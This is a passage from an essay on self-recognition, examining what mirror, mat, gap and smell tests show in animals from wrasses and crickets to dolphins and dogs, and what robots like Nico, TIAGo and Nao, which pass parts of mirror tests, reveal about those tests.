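An animal that recognises itself can still fail the mark test if it doesn't notice the mark, doesn't care about it or can't reach it. Rhesus monkeys, like gorillas, avoid direct eye contact, so they may not look at the reflected face long enough to see the mark. Even in species that pass, many individuals fail. In the studies that Kohda and colleagues counted, about half of the six orangutans and 70 percent of the 15 gorillas failed.

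Animals that fail one test and pass another are the best evidence that such failures can mislead. The six wrasses that ignored blue and green marks scraped at brown ones. If that scraping showed self-recognition, an experiment with only blue marks would have missed it. Rajala's two monkeys failed the mark test but used a mirror to groom their implants. In both cases the result depended on the animal's interest in the mark, while its ability presumably stayed the same.

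Kohda and colleagues propose more broadly that any animal that can use a mirror to find things has probably recognised itself already, which would include pigs, macaques, crows and chickens. This seems too generous. An animal can learn that food in a mirror is really behind it without learning anything about its own reflection, just as a driver can watch the car behind in her mirror without seeing herself. Kohda and colleagues concede that the marmosets which tried to eat chocolate cream off the mirror could probably use a mirror to find things without recognising themselves. If every failure of the mark test might be a false negative, the test can't show that any species lacks self-recognition, and the researchers would need some other result that could count against their view.

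Failures are just as hard to interpret on the matching account. A macaque can presumably match a movement it sees to one it feels, yet it ignores the mark. Either it does not apply this ability to the mirror, or it does but has no interest in the result, and the mark test alone can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

### Recognising a face and knowing that it is one's own

An animal that passes a test with a live mirror may be matching movements, recognising its face or doing both. A photograph doesn't move, so an animal that passes with one must be using something it remembers, though it may have needed to match movements to learn it. Kohda and colleagues suggested in 2023 that matching may be a crucial first step for the wrasse. The fish would find out that the image moves when it does, and only then form a mental image of its own face. Action prediction could thus help a fish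 learn to recognise itself, even if the fish can later do so without it.

Many fish recognise one another's faces, an ability that Kohda, Sogawa and Sowersby (2024), in *The ability of teleost fishes to recognize individual faces*, connect with self-recognition. But an animal can recognise a face without knowing that it is its own. Perry could have seen the man in the supermarket mirror often enough to recognise him at a glance, and still have followed the trail of sugar without realising that he was that man. The wrasses may likewise have tolerated their own photographs because the face was familiar, not because they knew it was theirs.

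The photographic mark test is harder to explain in this way, because the fish saw a spot on a picture and scraped their own throats. Perry's behaviour changed in a similar way once he realised that the man in the mirror was himself. But one could still describe the fish's behaviour without assuming that they represent themselves. A dashboard warning light leads a driver to check her engine, although nothing in the light represents her or the car. After a week in front of a mirror, each fish might likewise treat one particular face as an indicator of the state of its own body. In Musholt's terms, the photograph would then give the fish only self-related information.

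However, a driver has to learn what each light means, and these fish had never seen a mark on that face before. They seem to have had a more general link between places on the face and places on their own bodies. So far researchers have painted the spot only on the throat. They could test how general the link is by painting it on the cheek or the flank and seeing whether the fish scrapes there.

To pass de Sá Pereira's test, the fish would also have to ascribe the same property to itself and to others. A wrasse bites a parasite it sees on another fish and scrapes at one it sees on itself. It might do both because it understands that either fish can have a parasite, or because it has two separate routines, one for the face it knows from the mirror and one for other fish. Size would make a better test than parasites. A fish that has learned its own length from a mirror could use it to decide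 which rivals to challenge and which holes it can hide in. If it did both without further training, it would be using a fact about itself in the same way as a fact about another fish.

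## What animals know of their own actions and bodies without a mirror

An animal can learn how wide it is by squeezing through gaps, without seeing its reflection. Researchers have therefore used tests without mirrors to find out what animals know about themselves, especially animals such as macaques and dogs that usually fail the mark test. Some of these animals do very well. But an animal can pass several of the tests with only a learned forward model, and it can cope with the effects of its own actions with even less.

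### How a cricket copes with its own noise

Male crickets sing by rubbing their forewings together, and their ears are on their front legs. According to Fukutomi and Carlson, the song is louder than 100 decibels at its source, yet a singing cricket can still respond to other sounds. James Poulet and Berthold Hedwig recorded from individual neurons to find out how. Crickets rarely sing during such recordings, but Hedwig had found that injecting certain chemicals into the brain could set off the song. They found particular cells that let the cricket keep responding to other sounds as it sings, including one neuron that suppresses the hearing neurons during chirps. Whitford and Ford add that this suppression keeps the receptors from tiring.

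The moving wings also stir the air, and crickets have wind sensors at the rear of the body that normally help them detect an approaching predator. Schöneich and Hedwig (2014), in *Corollary discharge inhibition of wind-sensitive cercal giant interneurons*, studied crickets whose nervous systems produced the rhythm of the song without the air currents that singing causes. When the researchers blew air at the sensors during this rhythm, the neurons that trigger escape fired less than when they did so at other times. In two of these neurons, the inhibition kept strictly in time with the rhythm.

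The crickets were not stirring the air, so only a corollary discharge can explain the inhibition. The neurons responded less even though the air came from the researchers, so the signal evidently weakens the response to any stimulus that arrives at certain moments in the song, whoever caused it. A cancelling signal is enough for this. The result also shows that an animal can avoid startling itself without sorting each stimulus into self-caused or outside. The second premise of the first position presupposes such sorting.

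### Which cursor is mine?

Researchers can test whether a macaque recognizes that it caused something by giving it a choice that depends on whether it did. De Waal cites a 1995 experiment by Jorgensen, Hopkins and Suomi in which macaques distinguished a cursor they controlled from one that moved on its own.

*Self-agency in rhesus monkeys* (Couchman, 2012) used a harder version of the task. Humans and monkeys moved an icon with a joystick while a second icon partly matched their movements, and both species could identify the one they controlled. Pacific Standard's *The Monkeys Know What's Up* reports that six monkeys and 40 students took part. The second icon sometimes partly followed the joystick, sometimes moved in exactly the opposite direction and sometimes at random. An icon that moves in the opposite direction still starts and stops with the joystick, so an animal relying on timing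 alone couldn't tell it from the icon it controls.

Chimpanzees can do something similar. The Royal Society's *Chimpanzees are self-starters* (2011) describes a Kyoto University experiment in which chimpanzees saw two moving cursors and had to work out which one they could control. Takaaki Kaneko and Masaki Tomonaga tested three females with a trackball. When they added a slight delay or tilted the cursor's path, the apes did worse than chance, according to Live Science's *Amazing! Chimps Play Video Games and Grasp Who's Who*. An ape that couldn't tell the cursors apart should have been right about half the time, so the lower scores suggest that the apes often took the altered cursor for the one they didn't control. Kaneko suggested that small disturbances which people hardly notice might disrupt a chimpanzee's sense of agency.

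A fixed cancelling signal can't explain these results, because no animal is born with one suited to a joystick. A forward model could, if the animal learned which cursor movement to expect from each movement of its hand. But the task may not require a forward model. Like the babies who watched their own legs, the animals might have compared the movement they saw with the movement they felt, without predicting either.

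The University at Buffalo press release *Rhesus Monkeys Have a Form of Self Awareness* (2011) credited the monkeys with self-agency, which it described as the ability to understand that one is the cause of certain actions. Choosing the right icon does not establish that understanding, because a monkey could learn to pick whatever moves the way its hand does, much as it could learn to pick whatever is red.

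In *Launch! Self-agency as a Discriminative Cue for Humans (Homo sapiens) and Monkeys*, Smith, Shaw and colleagues (2021) report that humans and macaques learned by trial and error to sort events on a screen into two categories, depending on whether their own response had controlled the launch of an object. A macaque can thus use the fact that it caused something to make a further decision, which a cricket's cancelling signal doesn't allow. But the macaque could do this by noticing that the launch followed its response, without representing itself as the cause.

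### Dolphins that repeat themselves

In the cursor tasks, the animal monitors what it is doing at the time. *Body and self in dolphins* (Herman, 2012) reviews experiments in which bottlenose dolphins had to keep track of what they had just done.

Trainers taught two dolphins, Elele and Hiapo, a hand gesture that meant "repeat". A trainer first signalled for a behaviour, such as swimming belly-up while waving the fins. When the dolphin came back, the trainer either asked for a repeat or signalled for something else, so the dolphin couldn't know in advance whether it would need to remember. Elele repeated the behaviour correctly on 114 of 127 trials, which covered 32 behaviours, and Hiapo on 62 of 109. Herman estimates that guessing would succeed at most about one time in eight.

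Two further results suggest that the dolphins remembered their own actions rather than the trainer's gestures. Elele could repeat an action she had invented in response to a gesture that didn't specify what to do. She could also repeat an action a second time, when the last gesture she had seen was "repeat". Another dolphin, Akeakamai, was still right more than 70 percent of the time after delays of up to 90 seconds.

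A dolphin called Phoenix learned a second gesture, "any", which meant to do something different from what she had just done. She had five possible actions, all involving the same float, such as leaping over it or touching it with her tail. After a first action, the trainer gave three more instructions, each "repeat" or "any", and Phoenix earned a reward only if she got the whole sequence right. She got 585 of 638 sequences right.

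That is much better than chance, although "any" is an easy instruction by itself. If Phoenix had picked one of the five actions at random each time, she would have obeyed "any" four times out of five and "repeat" once out of five. The trainers used all eight possible orders about equally often, so she would have completed

((4/5 + 1/5) / 2)³ = 1/8

of the sequences, compared with the 92 percent she achieved.

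Herman concludes that the dolphins have a sense of agency and are conscious of their actions, because a person told to "do that again" would have to recall the action consciously. The analogy is reasonable but not conclusive, since the patient RS could point accurately to a touch she hadn't felt. The task requires the dolphin to represent an action it isn't performing, though not to predict anything, because the action is over. An offline model also needs to represent actions that aren't being performed.

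Elele also learned gestures for nine parts of her body, including the melon, a rounded area on her forehead that she can't see. Trainers could then tell her to touch a floating frisbee with her dorsal fin, or to toss a surfboard with her genital area, which she had never done before. She touched the right object with the right part on 85 percent of 196 trials. Tossing was harder, but she succeeded on 68 percent of 50 trials, compared with about 11 percent expected from guessing.

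This is some of the best evidence that an animal represents its body as an object. Elele could combine a body part with different uses, and a use with different body parts, which is close to what Evans's generality constraint requires. The constraint also requires her to think of other bodies in the same way, and the evidence for this is less direct. Herman describes dolphins that copied other dolphins and people, raising their tails when a person raised a leg, so they could relate another's body to their own. It would be more convincing if Elele could use her gesture for "tail" to pick out another dolphin's tail.

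### Standing on the thing one has to hand over

A more direct test of whether an animal treats its body as an object began with children. The psychologist Jean Piaget noticed that toddlers have trouble handing over a blanket they are sitting on. Those younger than about 18 to 24 months don't move off it and eventually give up. In a later version by Moore and colleagues, children had to step off a mat attached to a shopping cart before they could push the cart. Children who did this more efficiently also did better on the mark test, even after the researchers allowed for age.

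Dale and Plotnik (2017), in *Elephants know when their bodies are obstacles to success*, adapted the task for 12 Asian elephants. An elephant stood on a rubber mat, picked up a stick and passed it forward to an experimenter. In the test condition, a rope tied the stick to the mat, so the elephant couldn't pass it without stepping off.

| Condition | Average number of trials, out of 48, in which an elephant stepped off |
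|---|---|
| Stick tied to the mat | 42.3 |
| Stick not tied to anything | 3.3 |
| Experimenter tugs the mat, but the elephant can pass the stick without moving | 12.1 |

Learning during the experiment explains little of this. Six elephants succeeded on their first trial, and on average they succeeded on 9.5 of the first 12. Eight elephants did the test before the version with the untied stick. They stayed on the mat in nearly all the untied-stick trials, so they hadn't simply learned to step off.

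An elephant might still have stepped off to get a better pull on something that wouldn't move. To exclude this, Dale and Plotnik would have needed to make the stick just as hard to move for some other reason, but they couldn't find an object heavy enough to resist an elephant's pull.

In *Dogs (Canis familiaris) recognize their own body as a physical obstacle*, Lenkei, Faragó and colleagues (2021) asked dogs standing on a mat to hand their owners a toy that was tied to either the mat or the ground. The toy wouldn't lift in either case. On the first trial, 27 of 32 dogs left the mat when the toy was tied to it, compared with 14 of 32 when the toy was tied to the ground. Dogs also left sooner when the toy was tied to the mat, and more often kept it in their mouths, which suggests that they were still trying to deliver it. When the toy was tied to the ground, dogs that left had usually let go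 of it first. When the experimenter tugged the mat, only 5 of 49 dogs got off.

These controls show that the dogs weren't just reacting to a stuck toy or a moving mat. But a dog that pulls on a toy tied to its mat feels the toy resist and the mat tug at its paws at the same moment, and neither control reproduces that combination. A dog could have learned from ordinary life, perhaps from pulling at a blanket it was lying on, to step aside when the floor moves as it pulls. A learned forward model would explain this, because it links the dog's own pull to the tug under its feet. Lenkei and colleagues conclude that dogs may be able to represent the consequences of their actions and separate them from other stimuli. The least demanding version of that claim doesn't require the dog to represent its body as one heavy object among others.

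Experimenters could test the stronger claim by putting a sandbag on the mat instead of the dog. Dale and Plotnik note that the studies with children included a heavy weight for comparison. A dog that steps off the mat when its own body is in the way, and drags the sandbag off when the sandbag is in the way, would be applying the same idea to itself and to another object.

### Will it fit?

Like the warehouse robots described earlier, many animals have to judge which gaps they can get through. *Comparing the Performances of Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and Gorillas (Gorilla gorilla gorilla)* lists evidence that budgerigars adapt their flight to the width of a gap, hermit crabs find shells that fit, and ferrets, crows, rats and snakes choose openings of the right size.

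Dogs seem to judge whether they will fit through an opening before they reach it. *Body size awareness matters when dogs decide whether to detour an obstacle* describes an earlier experiment in which dogs faced one opening at a time and approached more slowly when it was too small. *That dog won't fit* counts an animal as aware of its body only if it can think about that body explicitly, as one object among others. Slowing down doesn't show that a dog can do this, and the first of the two robots avoided narrow gaps without any explicit self-representation.

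The more useful experiments change the animal's size. In *Snakes Elaphe Radiata May Acquire Awareness of Their Body Limits*, Khvatov, Sokolov and Kharitonov (2019) put 20 young rat snakes in a bright, bare chamber from which they could escape through one of three holes into a dark shelter. After the first stage, ten of the snakes swallowed a mouse, and the bulge kept them from using the hole they had learned to use, while the other ten kept their normal width.

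At first, the fed snakes didn't account for the mouse they had eaten. On their first trial after the meal, the ten fed snakes made 44 failed attempts. The unfed snakes, which faced a hole the experimenters had made too small, made 13. Both groups then improved. In the last stage, the experimenters rearranged the holes before every trial. The unfed snakes got through on their first attempt in 178 of 200 trials, and the fed snakes in 166. Random choice would have succeeded in about 67.

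Khvatov and colleagues think the snakes had become aware of the limits of their bodies. Rearranging the holes showed that the snakes hadn't just memorised a place. But in the last stage each snake stayed about the same width, and the right hole was always the widest one. A snake that had learned to choose the widest hole would have done just as well without taking its own body into account. The snakes often ran their muzzles round the edge of a hole before entering, which gave them a way to compare the holes.

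Rats did better in a similar experiment that Khvatov and colleagues summarise. They hardly ever tried a hole that was too small, even before training. In one series, the experimenters attached an object to the rats' heads on randomly chosen trials, and the rats changed their behaviour to match. The widest-hole rule can't explain this change. The rats' behaviour is therefore better evidence that an animal takes account of its present size, but a forward model can do this if the present state it works from includes the animal's width. As with the robot and its wide load, we would know more if the rats could also judge which holes another rat would fit through.

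### Bees, ants and wasps

Cockroaches did much worse than rats or snakes in tests of this kind. According to Khvatov and colleagues, the cockroaches learned where the open hole was but not that holes of a certain size were too small, and they had to start again whenever the experimenters moved the open hole.

*The exploration of consciousness in insects* (Chittka, Skeels and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Ravi and colleagues with bumblebees that varied a lot in size despite belonging to the same species. Larger bees avoided small gaps that smaller bees accepted. When a gap was only just wide enough, a bee would look at it from several angles and then turn her body to reduce the risk of hitting the sides. Locusts' perception of their own size also varies with their actual size.

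An adult bee doesn't grow, so she could learn from brushing against leaves which gaps to avoid and how to turn in narrow ones. A learned forward model is plausible, though an inherited link between wingspan and behaviour might explain some of what she does. Turning sideways shows that her control system takes her body's shape into account, but it doesn't show that anything in that system represents her body.

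Chittka and colleagues also describe desert ants that rescue trapped nestmates. In one experiment, researchers tied an ant down with a nylon thread and partly buried it. The rescuers dug only above its buried body parts, bit hard at the thread, and pulled gently on the ant's legs. Several ants often helped at once, so each had to avoid treating its own legs, or another rescuer's, as part of the trapped ant. Still, an ant might need only to distinguish the feel or smell of thread from that of a leg, and to know from its own movements which legs it was moving.

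The mirror tests on insects are less persuasive. Ants of the genus *Myrmica* reportedly passed, but Chittka and colleagues say the experiment lacked proper controls. Paper wasps are better subjects because they recognise one another's faces. When researchers painted visible marks on their faces, the wasps touched the mirror more than they did with transparent paint, but there was no evidence that they groomed the marked spot. They may have mistaken the reflection for an unfamiliar wasp.

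Honeybees have also taken a test like the one in which macaques could skip hard questions. Correct choices earned sugar and mistakes earned bitter quinine, and the bees left without choosing more often when the task was difficult. They carried this behavior over to a new task. They may have been monitoring their own uncertainty, or they may have learned which kinds of pattern tend to lead to quinine. Chittka and colleagues accept both possibilities. Their review is mainly about whether insects have experiences, and they think such findings together make this more likely, though none proves it. The gap experiments bear more directly on the separate question of whether an insect represents itself.

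### An olfactory mirror

Dogs learn much more from smell than from how another dog looks, so failing a visual test may be only weak evidence that they don't recognise themselves. Alexandra Horowitz therefore gave dogs samples of their own urine, some with a new odour added. De Waal reports that the dogs paid more attention to the altered samples than to their unaltered urine or the new odour alone. Researchers have since tried smell-based tests on other animals, and Browning and Veit note that in a 2024 study common garter snakes passed while ball pythons did not.

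The comparison with the new odour alone shows that the dogs were attracted by its combination with their own scent, not just by a strange smell. But a dog might pay attention to any familiar smell that had changed, and its own smell is presumably the most familiar of all. It could notice the change without recognising the smell as its own. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need to compare a dog's response to its own altered scent with its response to the altered scent of a dog it lives with, and to make the two scents equally familiar.

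Even if a dog clearly preferred its own scent, that wouldn't be equivalent to passing the mark test. A dog that sniffs a sample for longer is investigating the sample, not its body. A closer match would be a dog that smells something odd in its own scent and then checks its body, as some wrasses scraped their throats after seeing a marked photograph of themselves.

A urine sample also resembles a photograph in that it doesn't move when the dog moves. These tests therefore measure whether a dog recognizes a remembered smell, and it can pass them without action prediction in any of the four senses. Browning and Veit think it is even less clear what these tests show about self-awareness than what the original mirror test shows.

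### Where the abilities separate

Several of these abilities occur in animals that have shown little or no sign of recognising themselves in a mirror. *Comparing the Performances of Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and Gorillas (Gorilla gorilla gorilla)* notes that researchers have tested dogs, rats, hooded crows and Asian elephants for both body awareness and mirror self-recognition, and that only the elephants have shown signs of recognising themselves.

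| Animal | Ability shown without a mirror | Least demanding explanation | Usual mark-test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhesus macaque | Identifies the cursor it controls | Learned forward model, or matching felt and seen movement | Fails |
| Dog | Steps off a mat it has to hand over | Learned forward model | Fails |
| Asian elephant | Steps off a mat it has to hand over | Learned forward model | One of three passed |
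| Chimpanzee | Identifies the cursor it controls | Learned forward model, or matching felt and seen movement | Many pass, many fail |
| Bottlenose dolphin | Repeats its own actions and uses named body parts | Offline representation of actions, and probably a body-as-object model | Passes, in very few individuals |

The explanations for the first four animals are almost the same, although two of them usually fail the mark test and two sometimes pass. Either these tasks don't measure what causes the difference in mark test results, or that difference depends more on how the animals respond to mirrors than on what they know of themselves.

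Children begin to solve the mat task at about the age when they begin to pass the mark test, which seemed to suggest a closer connection between the two abilities. Lenkei and colleagues think that dogs' success on the mat task is the first sign that the two can exist separately. They prefer to think of self-representation as a set of more or less connected skills that varies between species. But they also suspect that dogs fail the mark test because it relies on vision. If so, dogs might have the underlying ability and lack only a suitable way to show it.

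Macaques are a better test, because they see well and can use mirrors to find food. Herman argues that if animals could learn to recognise themselves just by matching their movements to the image, many more species ought to pass, especially monkeys. The cursor experiments strengthen his objection, because they show that macaques can match their own movements to something they see and use the match to make a choice. So a macaque that ignores the mark on its face probably doesn't lack that ability. It may have no interest in the mark or hardly look at it. Otherwise, it doesn't get from "that moves when I move" to "that is what I look like", and being good at matching movements may not be enough for that step.

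## What robots and software that pass mirror tests show

Researchers know the mechanism behind a robot's behavior because they built it, whereas they can't inspect the mechanism that makes a macaque match its movements to a cursor but ignore the mark on its face. As Hafner, Loviken and colleagues (2020) point out in *Prerequisites for an Artificial Self*, they can also record a robot's sensory input and internal states while it moves. If a robot without a self-concept passes the mirror test, then passing doesn't require one. But the value of this evidence depends on which parts of the task the designers solved for the robot.

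### Nico and its reflection

Nico was a humanoid robot at Yale University with the proportions of a one-year-old child. Gold and Scassellati (2007), in *A Bayesian Robot That Distinguishes "Self" from "Other"*, programmed it to compare three explanations for the movement of each object it saw:

- **Inanimate.** The object seems to move at random, because of noise in the camera or because someone dropped it.
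- **Self.** The object tends to move when Nico's motors are running.
- **Animate other.** The object tends to move when its own "motors" are running, which Nico has to infer because it can't observe them.

The "self" explanation needs only two probabilities: the chance of seeing movement when Nico's motors are running and the chance when they are still. This is about the simplest forward model possible, since it predicts whether something will move but not where or how fast.

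Some invented figures show how quickly such weak evidence adds up. Suppose an image of the robot's own arm matches its motors in 90 percent of video frames, and an unrelated object matches them in 50 percent. Each matching frame is then 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as likely if the image is the robot's own. If the frames are independent, ten matching frames give

1.8¹⁰ ≈ 357

so they favour "self" by about 357 to 1. A mismatch multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so nine matches and one mismatch would favour "self" by only about 40 to 1. The starting assumptions matter too. Nico began by treating "inanimate" as eight times as likely as "self", which would reduce 357 to 1 to about 45 to 1.

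Nico first watched its own arm for four minutes without a mirror, while the arm made a one-second sweep about every five seconds. All its probabilities started at 0.5, and by the end it had learned to expect movement 73 percent of the time when its motors were running and 11 percent of the time when they weren't. It then faced a mirror and classified its reflection as "self" after one complete movement of the arm. It classified Gold as an animate other while he sat almost still, drank water and juggled. A juggler often moves at the same time as Nico but keeps moving when Nico stops. Gold and Scassellati repeated the whole procedure 20 times, and Nico was right every time.

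*Learning About the Self and Others Through Contingency* describes an earlier system from the same laboratory that relied on the delay between the robot's action and the movement it saw. Both methods are simple. In *I, robot*, Scassellati told the Yale Alumni Magazine that Nico used "this dumb simple algorithm".

Gold and Scassellati concluded that the mirror test may have nothing to do with self-awareness, and may only measure how well an organism adapts to a new kind of visual feedback. This supports Mitchell's account of mirror self-recognition as a match between felt and seen movement. Sensors in the motors of their robot, Nico, detected whether the motors had stopped, so Nico was closer to matching felt movement with seen movement than to predicting movement from a command alone.

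Gold and Scassellati also admitted that Nico hadn't taken the complete test. It had no mark to find, had no model of its own appearance and never reached for its face. It also learned much faster than animals do. Chimpanzees, for example, usually need days with a mirror. Gold and Scassellati suggest that animals may have more complicated models, which take longer to learn and include expectations about location that don't hold in a mirror.

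The label "self" is weak evidence of self-awareness, because the program would work the same way if the category were called "type 2", and the label had no effect on what the robot did next. One feature of Nico looks more like self-representation. Its model of other people was a copy of its model of itself, so it could attribute the same property, running motors, to both itself and Gold. That comes close to passing de Sá Pereira's test, but only in the undemanding way that the warehouse robot did when width was the only property it could represent.

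### Learning the reflection

Nico could detect only whether something moved. Lanillos, Pages and Cheng (2020), in *Robot self/other distinction*, used TIAGo, a wheeled robot with one arm, which also learned where its hand should appear. Its program tests whether the robot is seeing itself by checking whether the robot's own actions caused what the camera sees.

The robot had already learned what visual motion follows when it moves its hand left or right, but it had never faced a mirror. When it first waved at one, it badly mispredicted where the reflected hand would appear. It then spent up to 20 seconds learning which positions in the image went with which joint angles. After that, accurate predictions raised the probability that it was looking at itself, and inaccurate ones lowered it.

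TIAGo recognised its reflection in all 100 trials, ten at each of ten positions. It also faced a similar robot that made the same movements after random delays. This time it found no relationship to learn, and it never classified the other robot as itself. It also rejected a person who was trying to copy its movements. (The other agent's hand sometimes pulled TIAGo's estimate of its own arm towards it, and TIAGo's arm then moved as if in imitation.)

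However, Lanillos and colleagues acknowledge that TIAGo would classify another robot as itself if the two moved in perfect synchrony. This would be an error through misidentification, because TIAGo would be right about how the arm was moving but wrong about whose it was. A corollary discharge can't lead to this kind of error, but recognising a reflection can, because the agent has to identify what it sees.

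People can make the same mistake. Lanillos and colleagues note that a person would also feel in control of an arm that always moved exactly when she commanded her own to move. If she then learned that the mirror was clear glass, she could still feel in control but conclude that the arm belonged to someone else. TIAGo couldn't make that distinction because its program treats "this is me" and "I caused this" as the same claim.

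### Finding the mark

Hoffmann, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Robot in the mirror*, worked on the parts of the mirror test left out of the experiments with Nico and TIAGo. They divided the test into three steps: identifying the reflection as oneself, detecting the mark and reaching for it. They then programmed Nao, a small humanoid robot, to touch coloured sticky notes on its face.

To detect the mark, Nao needed a model of its own face. A neural network learned from 800 photographs of the robot's reflection to predict what the face would look like at each angle of the head. The program could then subtract the predicted image from what the camera saw, much as a comparator does. But the network predicted some parts of the face poorly, especially the eyes, so a simple subtraction picked out many areas without marks. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore scored each point in the image by how unusual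 its error was:

score = (error − average error) / variance of the error

Suppose the error averages 4 with a variance of 4 at a point on the forehead, and 10 with a variance of 40 at a point on the eye. If the error is now 24 on the forehead and 30 on the eye, the forehead scores 5 and the eye scores 0.5, so the program picks the forehead as the place with the mark, even though the error there is smaller.

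The researchers taught the robot to reach for the mark by moving its arm and head by hand so that it touched different parts of its face, while a second network learned which joint angles went with each place in the image. The method also worked on another Nao with a very different face after the researchers repeated the training.

Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that their robot passed because they had engineered some of the steps. They assumed the first step, since nothing in the program checked whether the face in the mirror was the robot's own. If an identical Nao with a sticky note on its forehead had stood behind clear glass, the tested robot would presumably have reached for its own forehead. The cleaner wrasses did better in a similar situation, since none scraped its own throat when it saw a marked neighbour.

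| Step | Nico | TIAGo | Nao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the reflection as oneself | Learned to match movement | Learned to predict the hand's position | Assumed by the designers |
| Know what one's face looks like | Not attempted | Not attempted | Learned from photographs |
| Find the mark | Not attempted | Not attempted | Used errors in the predicted face |
| Reach for it | Not attempted | Not attempted | Learned from poses set by hand |

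None of the three robots therefore did everything that Gallup's chimpanzees did.

### Two readings of the same machines

Gold and Scassellati take the robots to show that the mirror test doesn't require a self-concept. Anderson and Gallup had rejected this reading by 2015, when they compared such robots to monkeys trained to touch marks. Someone who memorises the answers to an intelligence test gets a higher score without becoming more intelligent. They argued that a robot's program likewise bypasses whatever makes self-recognition possible in humans and great apes, and that similar behaviour does not show that the underlying mechanisms are even remotely related.

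Similar behaviour can come from very different mechanisms, so we can learn little from Nico about how chimpanzees recognise themselves. But for the same reason, a chimpanzee's behaviour doesn't prove that it has a self-concept, which is a problem for Gallup's argument. He still needs his premise that an animal can't recognise its own image without already having a self-concept. A single machine that recognised its own image without a self-concept would be a counterexample.

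His defenders can reply that no robot has worked out by itself that the image in the mirror shows its own body. If an engineer combined Nico's classifier with Nao's face model and reaching routine, the new robot would identify its reflection, find the mark and touch it, though no part of it would look much like a self-concept. But the engineer would have known from the start that an image that moves with the robot shows the robot's body, and would have used this knowledge to connect the classifier to the arm. A chimpanzee has to make that connection itself.

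This is a good reply, but making it means accepting that a mechanism without a self-concept could produce the behaviour, which weakens the original claim. It also leaves open how likely animals are to evolve or learn such a mechanism, and experiments on robots can't settle that. They do show that the test has separate parts, and that success at one part doesn't guarantee success at the others.

More varied tests might help show whether an animal that passes the mark test really recognizes itself. Anderson and Gallup describe a 1985 experiment by Menzel and colleagues in which chimpanzees found food behind a barrier by watching their own hand in a mirror. Rhesus monkeys failed, and threatened the reflected hand as if it belonged to another monkey. Anderson and Gallup suggest giving this task to monkeys that have learned to pass the mark test, because real self-recognition should carry over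 to it.

Justin Hart, a doctoral student at Yale, later programmed Nico for this task as well. His software predicted where Nico's hand would appear and used this to work out the mirror's perspective, so that Nico could estimate the positions of objects from their reflections. In Science Illustrated's *Robot learns to recognise itself in a mirror*, Hart stressed that this was a test of spatial reasoning, not Gallup's test. According to Physics Today's *Student developing first self-aware robot* (2012), passing Gallup's test was still the project's ultimate goal.

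Recognising oneself in a distorting mirror may not require abstraction. Anderson and Gallup also report that six chimpanzees used convex, concave and three-panelled mirrors to examine themselves the first time they saw them, which the experimenters took as evidence of some capacity for abstraction. Nico would probably have recognised itself in these mirrors too, because its program ignored the shape of the image and tracked only when the image moved.

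If a robot used a mirror to examine its body, find hidden objects and ignore a marked twin, and its designers had prepared it for none of these tasks, its success would be much harder to dismiss. The designers' knowledge of the test could explain less of that success. We would still have to examine how the robot worked before concluding that it represented itself.

### Self-awareness by definition

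Some researchers have made stronger claims about software that never faces a physical mirror. In *Learning Shared Dynamics with Meta-World Models* (2018), Wu, Li and Wang trained neural networks on the Atari game Pong, in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and on five altered versions, including a mirror image and one with inverted colours.

Wu and colleagues trained the networks on the original game together with one altered version at a time. Each game had its own network, which compressed every frame into 32 numbers. A shared network used those numbers and the player's action to predict the numbers for the next frame. Sharing this network made the system more likely to represent the two games in the same way. To check whether it did, the researchers compressed a frame from one game and used the other game's network to turn it back into a picture. If the result was the matching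 frame of the other game, the system had learned how the two games correspond.

The method worked for all five versions when the training data contained matching frames from both games, and for four of them without matching frames. In the fifth, the top and bottom halves of the screen were swapped, so a paddle crossing the middle appeared split in two, and the system rarely found the correspondence.

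Wu and colleagues define an agent's self-awareness as the ability to unify its concept of itself across two environments, and conclude that agents with their model pass the mirror test. This conclusion rests mostly on the definition. The system learned to translate the whole scene, including the ball and the opponent's paddle, so it unified the opponent across the two games in the same way, which nobody would call self-awareness. By this definition, an agent could also become self-aware by matching a white paddle on a black background to a black paddle on a white one. The system used the agent's actions to predict what would happen, so it had a learned forward model, but none of their tests required it to represent one paddle as its own.

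In *The Role of Valence and Meta-awareness in Mirror Self-recognition* (2022), Bauermeister and Lanillos built recognition into the program. Their simulated agent could look at a mirror, a wall or a video of another face, and whenever it looked at the mirror, the program made it attend to its own facial expression. One agent started sad but had little access to its own mood. After it unexpectedly saw itself frown, its "valence" fell. An agent with better access to its mood stayed away from the mirror for longer.

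People also avoid mirrors when they expect to dislike what they see, and the model might help explain why. But "valence" in the model stands for how confident the agent is in its own plans, and the researchers set its "meta-awareness" by hand, by changing the strength of the connection between two layers. The variables are named after what they are meant to correspond to in people, so their names aren't evidence that the agent has feelings or is aware of itself.

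### A robot that works out its own shape

A machine can have a much richer model of its body than Nico had and still be unable to take a mirror test. In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson described a four-legged robot that started with no information about how its parts fitted together. It made a movement, recorded how its body tilted, and produced several candidate models of its structure that could explain the result. It then chose a movement for which the candidates made different predictions, tried it, and discarded the models that predicted the result poorly.

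Once the robot had a good model of itself, it used the model to simulate ways of walking before trying one. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot revised the model and found a new way to walk. Lipson and his group have since presented such self-models as a step towards self-awareness in machines.

Unlike Nico, this robot had an offline model, because it could predict the effects of movements it hadn't made. It also came close to having a body-as-object model. Its program represented the damaged leg, and the robot used that representation to choose how to move. But the robot applied its model only to itself. The evidence for a self-concept would be stronger if it could also use what it had learned about its own legs to predict how another damaged robot would walk.

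### Predicting one's words and predicting their effects

Much of the recent discussion of self-awareness in machines concerns language models, which may have no body. In *AI Awareness*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) define a system's awareness as its capacity to represent and reason about its own states, abilities and surroundings. They treat awareness as measurable and distinct from consciousness. They use "self-awareness" to include recognising one's own identity, knowledge and limits, and they doubt that the mirror test should be the only criterion for it.

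Li and colleagues report that language models already show some of these abilities in a limited form, such as estimating how likely an answer is to be correct. They note that other researchers attribute such results to sophisticated pattern recognition. A model's performance can change with the wording of a question, and its training data may have included the test.

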